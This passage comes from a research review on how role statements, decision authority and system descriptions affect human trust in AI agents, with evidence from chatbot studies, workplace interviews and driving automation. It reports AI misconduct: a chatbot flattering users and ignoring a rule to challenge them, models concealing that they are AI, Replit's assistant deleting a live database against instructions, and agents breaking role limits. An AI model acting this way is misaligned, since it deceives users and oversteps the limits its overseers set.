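| Close the activity with a scripted ending | Complied in 98% of sessions |
| Don't be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything | Praised or approved in 51.7% of its turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged in 1.2% of its turns |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the chatbot largely followed rules that anyone could check from the text and ignored rules about manner. The evidence on praise is debatable, because approving in half of all turns isn't approving "everything", and about 40% of the praise in the hand-coded sample was brief openers such as "Great". Still, the chatbot gave substantial praise in roughly a third of its turns.

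The evidence on challenging is stronger. An earlier version of the prompt did not mention challenging, and the rate under that version was also about 1%. So the instruction made no visible difference, although the participants also changed between versions. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even a rate several times higher would be very low. Over half the participants finished all four activities without a challenge.

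Users can see when a reply is too long, but they can't easily tell when the chatbot should have asked a question and didn't. If the firm had told participants that the chatbot would challenge weak plans, someone whose plan went unchallenged could reasonably have concluded that it was sound. Of the four promises in the table, this one would have done the most harm if participants had believed it.

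Following the prompt also wouldn't have made the chatbot good for its users. Participants who talked to it ended the trial slightly less committed to their career plans than those who wrote alone. The praise had no link to any outcome, but participants tended to end with more doubt the more often the chatbot pressed them for a decision, and no rule in the prompt forbade it to ask again. This is a correlation, and people who were already doubtful may have hesitated more and so drawn more requests.

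Models have more trouble following rules when something else in the conversation conflicts with them. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, Yeo and Kim (2026) gave 16 models that handle both images and text a range of system-prompt rules, then tested them with user requests that conflicted with those rules. Compliance fell sharply in the openly available models but stayed stable in the best commercial ones. Every model had the most trouble with rules that depended on what was in an image. Such rules are common in practice. For example, the expenses assistant must read a receipt correctly before it can follow the rule "decline any receipt in a foreign currency."

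Yeo and Kim also found that adding a system prompt substantially reduced accuracy on the underlying tasks. The accuracy figure in a role definition should therefore come from tests of the model with its full system prompt, because the developer's published score for the bare model may be too high.

Explicit bans also fail in real use. The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list include one in which Replit's assistant deleted a live database against its instructions.

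Some systems divide a job among several agents, each with its own role, such as programmer or tester. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of such systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. Agents that disobeyed their role specification accounted for 1.5% of the failures, and agents that disobeyed the task specification for 11.8%. A full role definition covers the task and its limits as well as the role's name, so broken role definitions accounted for about 13% of failures in all. This figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often agents break their roles. The models were also older than those now in use.

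### A rule to admit being an AI

Many role definitions say that a chatbot should not pass for a person, and the EU's AI Act makes this a legal matter. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether models admit to being an AI when asked directly. They put 20 versions of the question to each of six models under 35 system prompts and repeated every combination ten times, for 7,000 text trials per model. They counted evasive answers as failures.

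With an ordinary prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time, though EVI, from the voice company Hume, did so much less often. When the prompt gave the model a simple human character with a name and an age, disclosure fell below 50% in most of the models, even though the prompt did not tell them to hide anything. A firm that gives its customer-service assistant a human name to make it friendlier could therefore weaken a disclosure rule it intends to keep.

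In the hardest test, the prompt told the model to conceal that it was an AI, and disclosure fell below 1.5% in every model. When the researchers added an explicit rule at the start of the prompt, "Always disclose you are AI when asked," disclosure rose but stayed below 25%. The test is severe because the two instructions contradict each other, and an honest deployer would not include the one to conceal. It still shows that putting a rule first and stating it in absolute terms doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

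GPT-4o disclosed more often when people spoke to it than when they typed, while EVI showed no consistent pattern. A firm that tests its rule in text chat therefore can't assume the result holds by phone. Gausen and colleagues used single questions in English and did not test the newest models, so their rates may be out of date. Their recommendation, which depends less on the exact rates, is that developers build disclosure into the model through training, or into a closely attached filter, so that it doesn't depend on each deployer's prompt.

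### How small failure rates add up

An agent that follows a rule in almost every task can still be likely to break it at least once over many tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that the expenses assistant keeps its rule against contacting claimants in 97% of tasks, and that what happens in one task doesn't affect the others. The probability that it breaks the rule at least once is about 46% over 20 tasks (1 − 0.97²⁰) and about 95% over 100. To keep the risk over 100 tasks down to 5%, it would have to follow the rule in about 99.95% of tasks.

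An officer won't learn such rates quickly from experience on the job. An assistant that keeps to its rules on 97% of tasks will complete 20 in a row without a breach 54% of the time, and a 99.9% assistant will do so 98% of the time. If the officer thought the two equally likely at the start, then after 20 clean tasks she should put the odds at a little under two to one in favour of the better assistant. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below 1% needs about 300 clean tasks in a row.

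Breaches are rarely completely independent. Suppose they all happen when a receipt is missing, because the assistant then emails the claimant to ask for it. An officer whose 20 claims are complete runs no risk, while one with many incomplete claims runs a large one. The average is 97% whether or not breaches are independent. But the notice can describe breaches that follow a pattern, and a permission can target them. If breaches are scattered, the officer can only watch everything or accept the risk.

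### What reliability measures would add to a role statement

Rabanser and colleagues propose reliability metrics that could add numbers to a written role definition. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA requires web browsing and work with files, while τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They ran each task five times, and again with reworded requests, altered data formats and deliberate faults in the tools. Over those 24 months accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

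If an agent has high **consistency**, the officer can expect the same verdict on a claim tomorrow as today. Consistency remained low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues compare both the outcomes of repeated runs and the actions the agent takes. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. That could matter for a rule such as "check the policy before recommending", since an agent may take both steps in the wrong order.

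Testing the assistant with reworded requests would show whether it stays within its scope when an officer phrases a request in her own way. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. A firm that tests its rules with only one phrasing could therefore overestimate how well the assistant follows them.

Predictability matters for the promise that an assistant will tell users when it is unsure. It has two main parts, and an assistant can do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. An assistant that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as chance. Calibration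 improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A firm should therefore publish discrimination scores for its own tasks before promising that its assistant flags doubtful cases.

Safety on τ-bench depended on four constraints, covering unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, identity checks and attempts to get round company policy. Recent leading models broke them much less often than older ones, and most breaches were of low or moderate severity. The most common breach in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent can do this while staying within its authority, so a role definition that only lists permitted actions would not cover it.

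The safety score multiplies the breach rate by the average harm, which can hide differences that a firm would care about. An assistant that commits minor breaches (weight 0.25) in 3% of tasks gets the same score as one that commits severe breaches (weight 1) in 0.75%. A role statement would be more useful if it gave the breach rate and average harm separately for each rule.

The evidence behind such figures also needs scrutiny. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge breaches, and after removing faulty tasks they had only 26 from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, for a total of 130 conversations. Even if 130 independent conversations contained no breaches, the true breach rate could still be about 2%. These runs weren't independent, so it could be even higher. A figure in a role definition should therefore come with the number of tests, their date and the version of the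 model and prompt, because an old test no longer justifies trust once the system has changed.

How reliable an agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working alone, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes.

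## Roles, authority and accountability at work

A person can correct an AI agent's mistakes only if she can tell when it is wrong and has the authority to overrule it. At work, her employer decides how much authority she has, often without writing it down. Two firms might both call their software an "assistant", but staff might overrule it every day in one firm and hardly ever dare to in the other.

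### Assistant, arbiter and manager

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare and five in finance. The other five, whom the researchers grouped under management, included a recruiting director and two crew members at a large chain. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system.

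The researchers compared the systems by authority, meaning who issues the decision that counts, and accountability, meaning who has to justify it, explain it or bear the consequences. This gave them three roles.

| Role | Example | Who decides | What the worker answers for | What workers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Flags possible abnormalities on medical scans | The worker | Her own decision | When the output may be unreliable, and what else the system considered |
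| Arbiter | Approves or refuses loans | The system | Explaining the decision to the customer | Why the system refused, and what would change the result |
| Manager | Assigns shifts and tasks | The system, by default | Any departure from its output | How it shares out work over time, and how to challenge it |

The researchers chose these names to describe how each workplace used its system. They are not labels that employers gave to staff.

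Workers in all three roles asked for explanations, but for different purposes. A radiologist wanted the software to warn him when a scan's quality, such as its slice thickness, might limit the software's performance. Such warnings correspond to the limits in a role definition. He also thought experts and trainees needed different amounts of detail, but his system showed everyone the same thing.

Knowing the system's limits would have been less useful to the bankers, who did not get to accept or reject its verdict. Their systems returned answers such as "no" or "refer with caution", and the bankers then had to face the customer. One loan officer recalled that two friends in very similar circumstances had applied, and one was approved and the other denied. He could only apologize. Others described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem, and thought the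 system's assessments of these were too harsh. They had little ability to add this context or change the result.

Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the worker answers for a decision that the system made. The asymmetry also limits what calibrated trust can achieve. A banker may correctly believe that a refusal is wrong, but she can't overrule it. At most, her trust affects how firmly she defends the refusal and whether she encourages the customer to try again. Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios don't apply to her, because they measure how often people accept or reject advice, and she can't do either.

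When the system acted as manager, workers cared more about patterns than single outputs. A crew member wondered why one colleague was always at the bar and suspected that the system favoured faster workers. An explanation of one day's assignment wouldn't have settled that. He also missed talking to his managers and co-workers, which he did much less now that the system assigned the work.

The recruiting director's case matters most for role definitions because his system only made recommendations. The researchers still classed it as a manager, since people normally followed it and had to defend any other choice. "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team," he told the researchers. His employer could truthfully have described the system as an adviser that leaves the decision to a person, but that description would have misled new staff about how much freedom they had.

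The invented finance office could drift into the same arrangement. Suppose its notice still states that the assistant recommends and an officer decides, but her supervisor wants a written justification whenever she departs from a recommendation and never asks about the ones she accepts. To avoid the paperwork, she judges only 10 of the 30 foreign claims herself and accepts the assistant's verdict on the rest. She then gets 77.5 claims in 100 right instead of the 82.5 she could have got. Her trust in the assistant may be perfectly calibrated throughout, but she still over-relies on it because she has to justify her decision only when she rejects its advice.

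Sixteen interviews are enough to show that these arrangements exist, but not how common they are. Each role also came mostly from one line of work, so the bankers may have wanted explanations for customers because their job involves customers, regardless of the system they use. The researchers acknowledge this, and they did not interview customers, patients or the people who designed the systems. A 2024 paper reports the second half of the same sessions, so the interviews date from 2024 or earlier and mostly concern scoring and scheduling software, not today's agents. The workers also described what they wanted to know, which may differ from what would help them rely on the systems more accurately.

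### What an agent may do without asking

An employer that introduces an agent has to decide which actions it may take by itself. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied how willing people are to let an agent act by itself. Its 121 online participants, from the United States and Britain, first read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. The chatbots differed in whether their decisions, their reasons or both matched the participant's values, as measured by a questionnaire.

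Participants then considered six new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. For each, they chose which chatbot, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them. They declined every chatbot in 12% of the choices about consulting and 38% of the choices about acting. They did so in 27% of the choices about drafting a message they could edit before sending, but the drafting tasks were different, so that figure is less directly comparable.

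People did not seem more willing to let a chatbot act if it shared their values. When they would let one act, their choices split almost evenly between the three chatbots. These results fit Wischnewski and colleagues' point that delegation requires more trust than cooperation. But the choices were hypothetical, and answering both questions about the same tasks in one sitting may have encouraged people to answer them differently. People still picked a chatbot in 62% of the choices about acting, without having seen how it would handle the task.

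The usual compromise is an agent that asks before it acts. In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) asked employed adults in Germany to arrange a fictional business trip from Hamburg to Munich with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot submitted the travel request as soon as it had the details. For the other, it listed the details and waited for approval. The paper's summary gives 451 participants, but its analysis gives 462.

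Afterwards, people rated the chatbot on trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. The two groups did not differ significantly on any single rating. A test of all five together found a small difference (p = 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05), but such a test doesn't show which version people preferred. Age and gender had clearer effects on some ratings.

This suggests that a confirmation step has little effect on people's opinion of an agent, at least when nothing is at stake. A mistake in the invented trip would not have harmed the participants, whereas trust, as Lee and See define it, involves possible harm. The experiment also did not measure whether the confirmation step helped anyone catch an error, which is its main purpose. Hennekeuser and colleagues sensibly recommend automatic action for routine tasks and confirmation for risky ones, but they tested only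 one task.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) did measure errors. In the study, 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could only watch. The table compares the people who only watched with those who could do both. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 means that it covered everything the task needed.

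| Task | Score of the agent's plan | Watchers who trusted the plan | Correct results, watching only | Correct results, involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | 5 | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

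The people who only watched trusted the plan about 86% of the time when it was flawed and 87% when it was sound. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had almost no resolution. Part of this comes from the measure, which counted trust in any plan scoring below 5 as a mistake. The credit card plan scored 3, yet the agent still reached the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a clearer case of misplaced trust. It combined two trades into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them, yet nine in ten people had trusted the plan.

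Involvement did not make people's trust more accurate. All four groups judged the final result correctly about 65% of the time. Involvement also did little to improve the results, which were correct on average 54% of the time for the watchers and 56% for people involved in both stages, and it made the work more demanding.

The averages conceal gains on some tasks and losses on others. People fixed some of the currency trades by editing the plan, and some of the trips by correcting the agent when it picked an unsuitable itinerary. They made the alarm task worse by editing a plan that was already right. Some of this is unavoidable, because an agent that succeeds 98% of the time has almost no room to improve and one that always fails can't get worse. Still, the pattern matches the worked example of the 100 claims. Intervention helps where the agent is weak, and an employer that knows where that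 is can ask for approval at those steps and leave the others alone.

### Expertise, trust and checking

Approval is not a useful check if the person who gives it can't tell good work from bad. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company use the same AI coding agent for 30 minutes. The task came from a test the company had once given to applicants for a data-science job.

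Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions warned that the data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent usually invented a measure of leaving from some of the columns and then used those same columns to predict it. The resulting model looks very accurate, but its accuracy is meaningless, like that of predicting a temperature in Fahrenheit from the same temperature in Celsius. Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. None of the 11, including four experts, noticed it.

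Before starting, participants answered four questions about how much they trusted AI with data work and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who trusted it more were more confident in their results at the end (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or valid.

Ma and colleagues give no statistic for whether trust predicted checking, but they list each person's trust score and style of review, which allows a rough test. The people who checked the agent's work most carefully were, on average, the most trusting. On a scale where 0 is the group's average, the four who reviewed the work critically had an average trust score of about +0.68, compared with −0.06 for the nine who reviewed it superficially and −0.14 for the six who mainly asked the agent questions.

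The study has too few participants to show that trust improves checking, and expertise better explains the pattern. All four critical reviewers were experts, and experts tended to trust AI more. Only one participant was an expert with low trust, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise and trust. Its results do count against using a trust questionnaire to find out who is checking. The participant with the lowest trust score was a designer who read the agent's output, felt uneasy about it and relied on it anyway, because "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

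Participants also misjudged how much they delegate. The researchers asked them how involved they usually are when working with AI, then rated each person's involvement during the session on the same five-point scale. Seven of the 12 novices claimed more involvement than they showed, and none claimed less. One designer said he leads the work when he uses AI. In the session, he sent the agent two messages, submitted a notebook with every required part, and afterwards could not answer any of the questions about how his model worked. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the question was about people's usual work and this task was unfamiliar to many of them.

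Participants' observed involvement predicted outcomes better than anything they said about themselves. The more a participant led the work, the better they understood the result (a correlation of 0.73) and the less of the work they finished (−0.59). An employer that wants staff to take responsibility for an agent's work therefore has to give them time to be involved in it. Participants had only half an hour, for one task at one company, and people with longer deadlines might be able to both understand the work and finish it.

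Telling staff to "review the output" may not be enough either. In a separate exercise without AI, participants looked for planted errors in an analysis. Most found errors that were plain from the text, and 70% spotted that the author had wrongly excluded certain employees. Nobody noticed that the author had misread a correlation of almost zero, because finding that error required comparing the text with the numbers. A role definition could assign such comparisons to the reviewer. For the finance officer, that might mean checking the amount and currency on the receipt against the figures the assistant used.

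### When an AI stands in for a colleague

Andersson and Elmqvist describe twin agents, which answer questions on behalf of an absent colleague. The name comes from the digital twins of engineering, which are computer models of physical systems such as machines. Engineers want a digital twin to match the original as closely as possible, but Andersson and Elmqvist consider a twin agent a failure if it passes for the person. By their definition, a twin agent should also never commit that person to anything.

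Suppose an engineer called Maria is on leave, and a colleague asks her twin agent whether she would accept a June launch. The agent replies that she would. The colleague is surprised, and there are three possible reasons:

- **Schema gap:** The agent's picture of Maria is incomplete or wrong. Perhaps it draws on documents from before she changed her mind.
- **Epistemic gap:** The agent is right, and the colleague doesn't know Maria's view.
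- **Model artifact:** The language model has made the answer up, or has agreed with the question in order to please.

The colleague should discard the answer if the cause is a schema gap or a model artifact and accept it if the cause is an epistemic gap, but she can't tell the three causes apart.

Showing the source of each answer, as Andersson and Elmqvist suggest, would settle some of these doubts. If the agent cites a memo, the colleague can open it to check whether the agent invented the claim, and the memo's date helps her judge whether Maria may have changed her mind since. This doesn't work for answers that the agent infers, which are the ones where a twin agent offers more than a search of Maria's files.

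Andersson and Elmqvist's claim that colleagues can't learn from practice where a twin agent fails seems too strong. When Maria returns from leave, her employer could ask her to mark a sample of her twin's answers as right or wrong. Andersson and Elmqvist also want colleagues to have an easy way to refer doubts to the real person, which would produce the same kind of feedback.

Twin agents can also create a mismatch like the bankers'. If the team schedules a June launch because of the agent's reply, people may hold Maria to a promise she never made. The rule that a twin agent must not commit its original to anything is hard to apply in conversation, because "she would be fine with June" works as a commitment even if nobody intends it as one. A twin agent's role definition would also need to cover the listeners, for instance by requiring them to confirm any decision with Maria before acting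 on it. There is some evidence that workers would accept such a limit. Lee and colleagues cite research in which workers accepted AI agents that stand in for managers as an addition to talking with the manager, but not as a replacement.

### Stating who decides and naming a role

None of these studies directly compared role names with decision authority by describing the same system to some people with a role name and to others with a statement of who decides. Decision authority probably has the larger effect on how much people rely on a system, because it changes what they can do. For example, a banker can't overrule the loan system, whatever her bank calls it. In Park and colleagues' experiment, moving from asking to delegating raised refusals by 26 percentage points on the same tasks. Names and descriptions, by contrast, have mostly changed people's ratings, and much of that effect faded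 with use.

The case that authority makes reliance more *accurate* is much weaker. In He and colleagues' study, participants who could correct every step did hardly better than people who only watched. Everyone in Ma and colleagues' study had full control over the work they submitted, yet most of those who built a model missed its central flaw. Authority lets people reject a bad output but doesn't help them recognise one. So a statement that the finance officer approves or refuses each claim works best alongside a statement that the assistant often misreads foreign receipts, so that she knows checking is her job and where to do it.

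A statement of authority must also match what happens in the office. Lee and colleagues advise employers to decide before introducing a system where it will fit in the chain of decisions and who will be accountable for its outputs. For the finance office, that would mean telling the officer whether she has to justify a refusal, whether anyone will blame her for accepting a wrong recommendation, and where to send a claim she can't settle.

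There is little evidence from real workplaces on this point. The 16 interviews covered real jobs but didn't measure reliance. The experiments measured ratings, choices or errors, but they used an invented trip, hypothetical requests and simulated bank accounts. Ma and colleagues observed professionals doing a realistic task, but only for half an hour each, and they didn't vary who made the final decision.

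A firm with many teams could fill part of the gap with a randomized trial in which every team uses the same assistant. One group would receive a notice that officers may refuse any recommendation, a second would receive the notice and have supervisors who stop asking for justifications, and a third would receive neither. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether the wording has any effect without a change in practice, and comparing the first and second would show what the change in practice adds. Auditors would have to re-examine a sample of accepted recommendations as well as refused ones, since wrong recommendations that officers accept would otherwise go undetected. The trial would need to last for months, because officers will believe the notice only once they have seen what happens to a colleague who refuses.

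## Driving, aviation and control rooms

Few employers have watched staff use an AI agent for months, but carmakers, armed forces and power companies have spent decades telling people what their automation can and cannot do. Researchers have followed some of those people as they used the automation repeatedly, including when it failed.

SAE International, an engineering body, has a standard that defines roles for driving automation at levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and keep its speed and distance, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car does all the driving, but the driver must be ready to take over if the system fails or prompts them to. At Level 4, the car needs no driver under certain conditions, such as at low speeds or in a city centre. Each level defines the automation's scope and the division of labour between car and driver, but buyers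 often see the product name before they learn the level.

### What a name permits

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Interviewers gave each person the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, with no brand or other information. They then asked whether various behaviours would be safe while using each one.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed people about five automated systems, all of which needed an attentive driver. According to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019), 48% of those asked about Tesla's Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. More people also thought they could safely read or text while using Autopilot,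 and 6% thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the other systems.

Of the five systems, only Super Cruise gave no warning when the driver let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead. Letting go was therefore closest to being permitted in Super Cruise, yet respondents were more likely to think it safe in Autopilot.

Respondents heard only a name, so the differences must come from the name or from what they already associated with it. Autopilot was probably the best known of the five, and some people may have been recalling news or advertising. The survey also measured opinions, which are weak evidence of what owners do. However, IIHS cites three fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Tesla's manual called the steering a "hands-on feature", but nobody can tell from the crashes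 whether the drivers had missed this or had read it and learned from uneventful trips to ignore it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for features that need a supervising driver, according to the agency's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla's website had also described a system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat."

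Tesla argued that it had "clearly and consistently" explained the need for supervision, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The judge sided with the DMV, ruling that the naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026).

She proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and so avoided that suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

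Tesla nevertheless sued in February 2026 to reverse the decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), the company argued that nobody could buy or use the features without being told repeatedly that they do not make the car autonomous. The DMV told reporters it would defend the ruling in court.

The main question in this dispute is whether an accurate statement of a system's limits can correct the impression left by a misleading label. The judge thought it could not, at least in advertising, but she was applying a legal test and did not measure what drivers believed. Researchers could measure this with Teoh's design by asking some people about "Full Self-Driving Capability" and others about "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", to see whether the word "Supervised" changes what they think the car lets them do.

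In a separate lawsuit, buyers accuse Tesla of misleading them with a claim on its website that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 an appeals court ruled that the buyers could not, for now, sue as a class, because they could not show that every member had been exposed to the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to review the ruling. A firm that relies on its warnings faces the same difficulty, because it has to know that users saw them.

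### What drivers learn from a description

Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) tested descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the one in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver must sometimes step in. There were three matched groups of 17 people. Each group read a different description of the same system, then everyone drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral thesis, describes the experiment in full.

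| Description | Trust over three drives | Alertness to the system's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the problems that would occur | Rose steadily | Present from the start |
| Incomplete, with no problems mentioned | Fell steadily and did not recover | Only after meeting each problem |
| Wrong, with extra problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Faded by the second drive for the problems that never occurred |

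To measure alertness, the researchers gave drivers a visual task during the drive and counted how often they completed it, since a driver who expects trouble should leave the task alone. Drivers with the correct description did less of the task in situations the system might not handle.

This is good evidence for the informing view, of a kind that is scarce for chatbots. The correct description identified situations that a driver could recognise, and drivers' attention then varied with the situation. A notice that only made people warier would have reduced their work on the side task in every situation. The groups were small, though, and the side task is an indirect measure of reliance.

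Readers of the incomplete description trusted the system a little more at first, then lost some of that trust with each unexpected problem. This fits Lee and See's observation that people tolerate faults they know about. Overstating the problems did no lasting harm to trust, and the thesis concludes that "the more information given, the better, in the long run."

That advice overlooks how quickly drivers forget. People tended to lose track of limits they had read about but not encountered, which is appropriate when the limits are imaginary. But the same happened with real limits in a follow-up on public roads, where 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. Drivers are least likely to learn about rare failures from experience, so written warnings are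 most useful for these failures, but drivers also tend to forget them. The thesis recommends periodic reminders, for instance on the car's display, but did not test them.

Drivers in the simulator ended up with roughly the same, correct understanding whatever they had read. An experiment by the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety organisation, had a different result. Its 90 participants, who had never used a Level 2 system, learned about a real car's system under an invented name. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation, one version of the training stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and the other stressed its capabilities and how much work it would save. After a drive on a Maryland highway, many of the differences in understanding and confidence between participants persisted, and some had grown.

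The disagreement is most likely due to differences in what drivers encountered. Beggiato's simulated motorway included situations that the system could not handle, and meeting them corrected people who expected none. A trouble-free drive gives optimists and sceptics the same evidence, and optimists can take it as confirmation. On this reading, people learn from experience, as the track-record view holds, but only about the failures they happen to meet, and their expectations about other failures still depend on how the system was first described to them.

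### When the automation needs help

How an automated system is described can also affect what happens in the seconds after it fails. Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler (2018) gave 40 people an introduction written to either raise or lower their trust, then put them in a simulated Level 3 car for a 17-minute motorway drive. Participants did an unrelated task between three traffic situations. In two of these they could choose whether to take over, and in the other they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle. *Driver Research*, a blog post by the simulator company FAAC, presents the study as a guide for driver training.

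People whose introduction had raised their trust looked at the road less and at their task more. When they had to take over, they needed 1.15 seconds longer on average, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 38 metres. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Puzzlingly, the group with raised trust also had 3.65 and 5 times higher odds of overruling the car in the two optional situations, although one would expect people who trust the car more to intervene less.

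Much of this fits the persuasion view, since an introduction changed trust and trust changed behaviour. But general wariness seems to have helped these drivers, whereas it would make the invented finance officer lose several correct verdicts. This is because the officer's two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, while a driver loses almost nothing by glancing at the road needlessly and missing an obstacle may be fatal. Indiscriminate caution can therefore be worthwhile for drivers, though it also defeats much of the purpose of Level 3 automation, which is to let the driver look elsewhere.

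Good performance can make people less watchful too. In Li's *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), people completed 16 trials in a driving simulator with automation that was 100%, 75% or 50% reliable. The more reliable systems rightly earned more trust, but also left people less aware of the driving situation. So accurately telling users that a system rarely fails may give them the right amount of trust and still leave them slow to react when it does.

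Carmakers do not always describe their systems' limits completely. Klingegård notes that for lane assistance, they typically mention unclear or damaged lane markings, blocked sensors and extreme temperatures, but rarely bright light or bad weather. What they disclose also varies greatly from one maker to another, so a driver who changes cars may rely on a list of limits that doesn't apply to the new one.

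Displays also leave gaps in drivers' understanding. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes with a Level 2 system, and gave half of them a short lesson on the display icons. Most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still out of the sensors' range. The lesson helped people notice that lane centring had switched off, but they often couldn't explain why, which they would need to know to anticipate it the next time.

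More recent European evidence is mostly about acceptance. FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) finds that drivers trust and use adaptive cruise control a great deal, and lane-keeping assistance less. The report considers the high figures good for road safety, which is true as long as drivers also know when to brake for themselves. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) gives reason to doubt that they do, because it describes many users as having a rudimentary understanding of the system and trusting it too much.

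### Showing what an agent is doing, and why

A description that someone reads beforehand can't cover the particular case in front of her. Military researchers who study uncrewed vehicles have therefore tried to put the missing information on the operator's screen. The US Army Research Laboratory developed a widely used scheme with three levels of *agent transparency*, each of which adds to the one before. Take an agent that plans patrols for a small fleet:

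- **What it is doing:** The agent proposes to send the boat, not the drone, to inspect a harbour.
- **Why:** The drone is faster, but the wind is above its limit.
- **What it expects:** The boat should arrive in 12 minutes, though the agent is unsure of the current.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of agent transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a best plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each level. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

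The agent's errors in this experiment were easier to catch because the operator had information the agent had not used, so she could see what was missing from its reasons. An agent that misread its own data would be harder to catch, because its reasons would look complete.

An experiment from the University of Western Australia, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), compared this approach with a more direct one. Participants again managed uncrewed vehicles and agreed or disagreed with automated advice. Everyone used both a low-transparency and a high-transparency display. Half also received feedback on their trust, with a message to take their time and check the display carefully whenever that trust was inappropriate.

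High transparency made people more accurate in using the advice. It also made them faster, lowered their perceived workload, and raised trust and ratings of usability. The feedback did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit of transparency.

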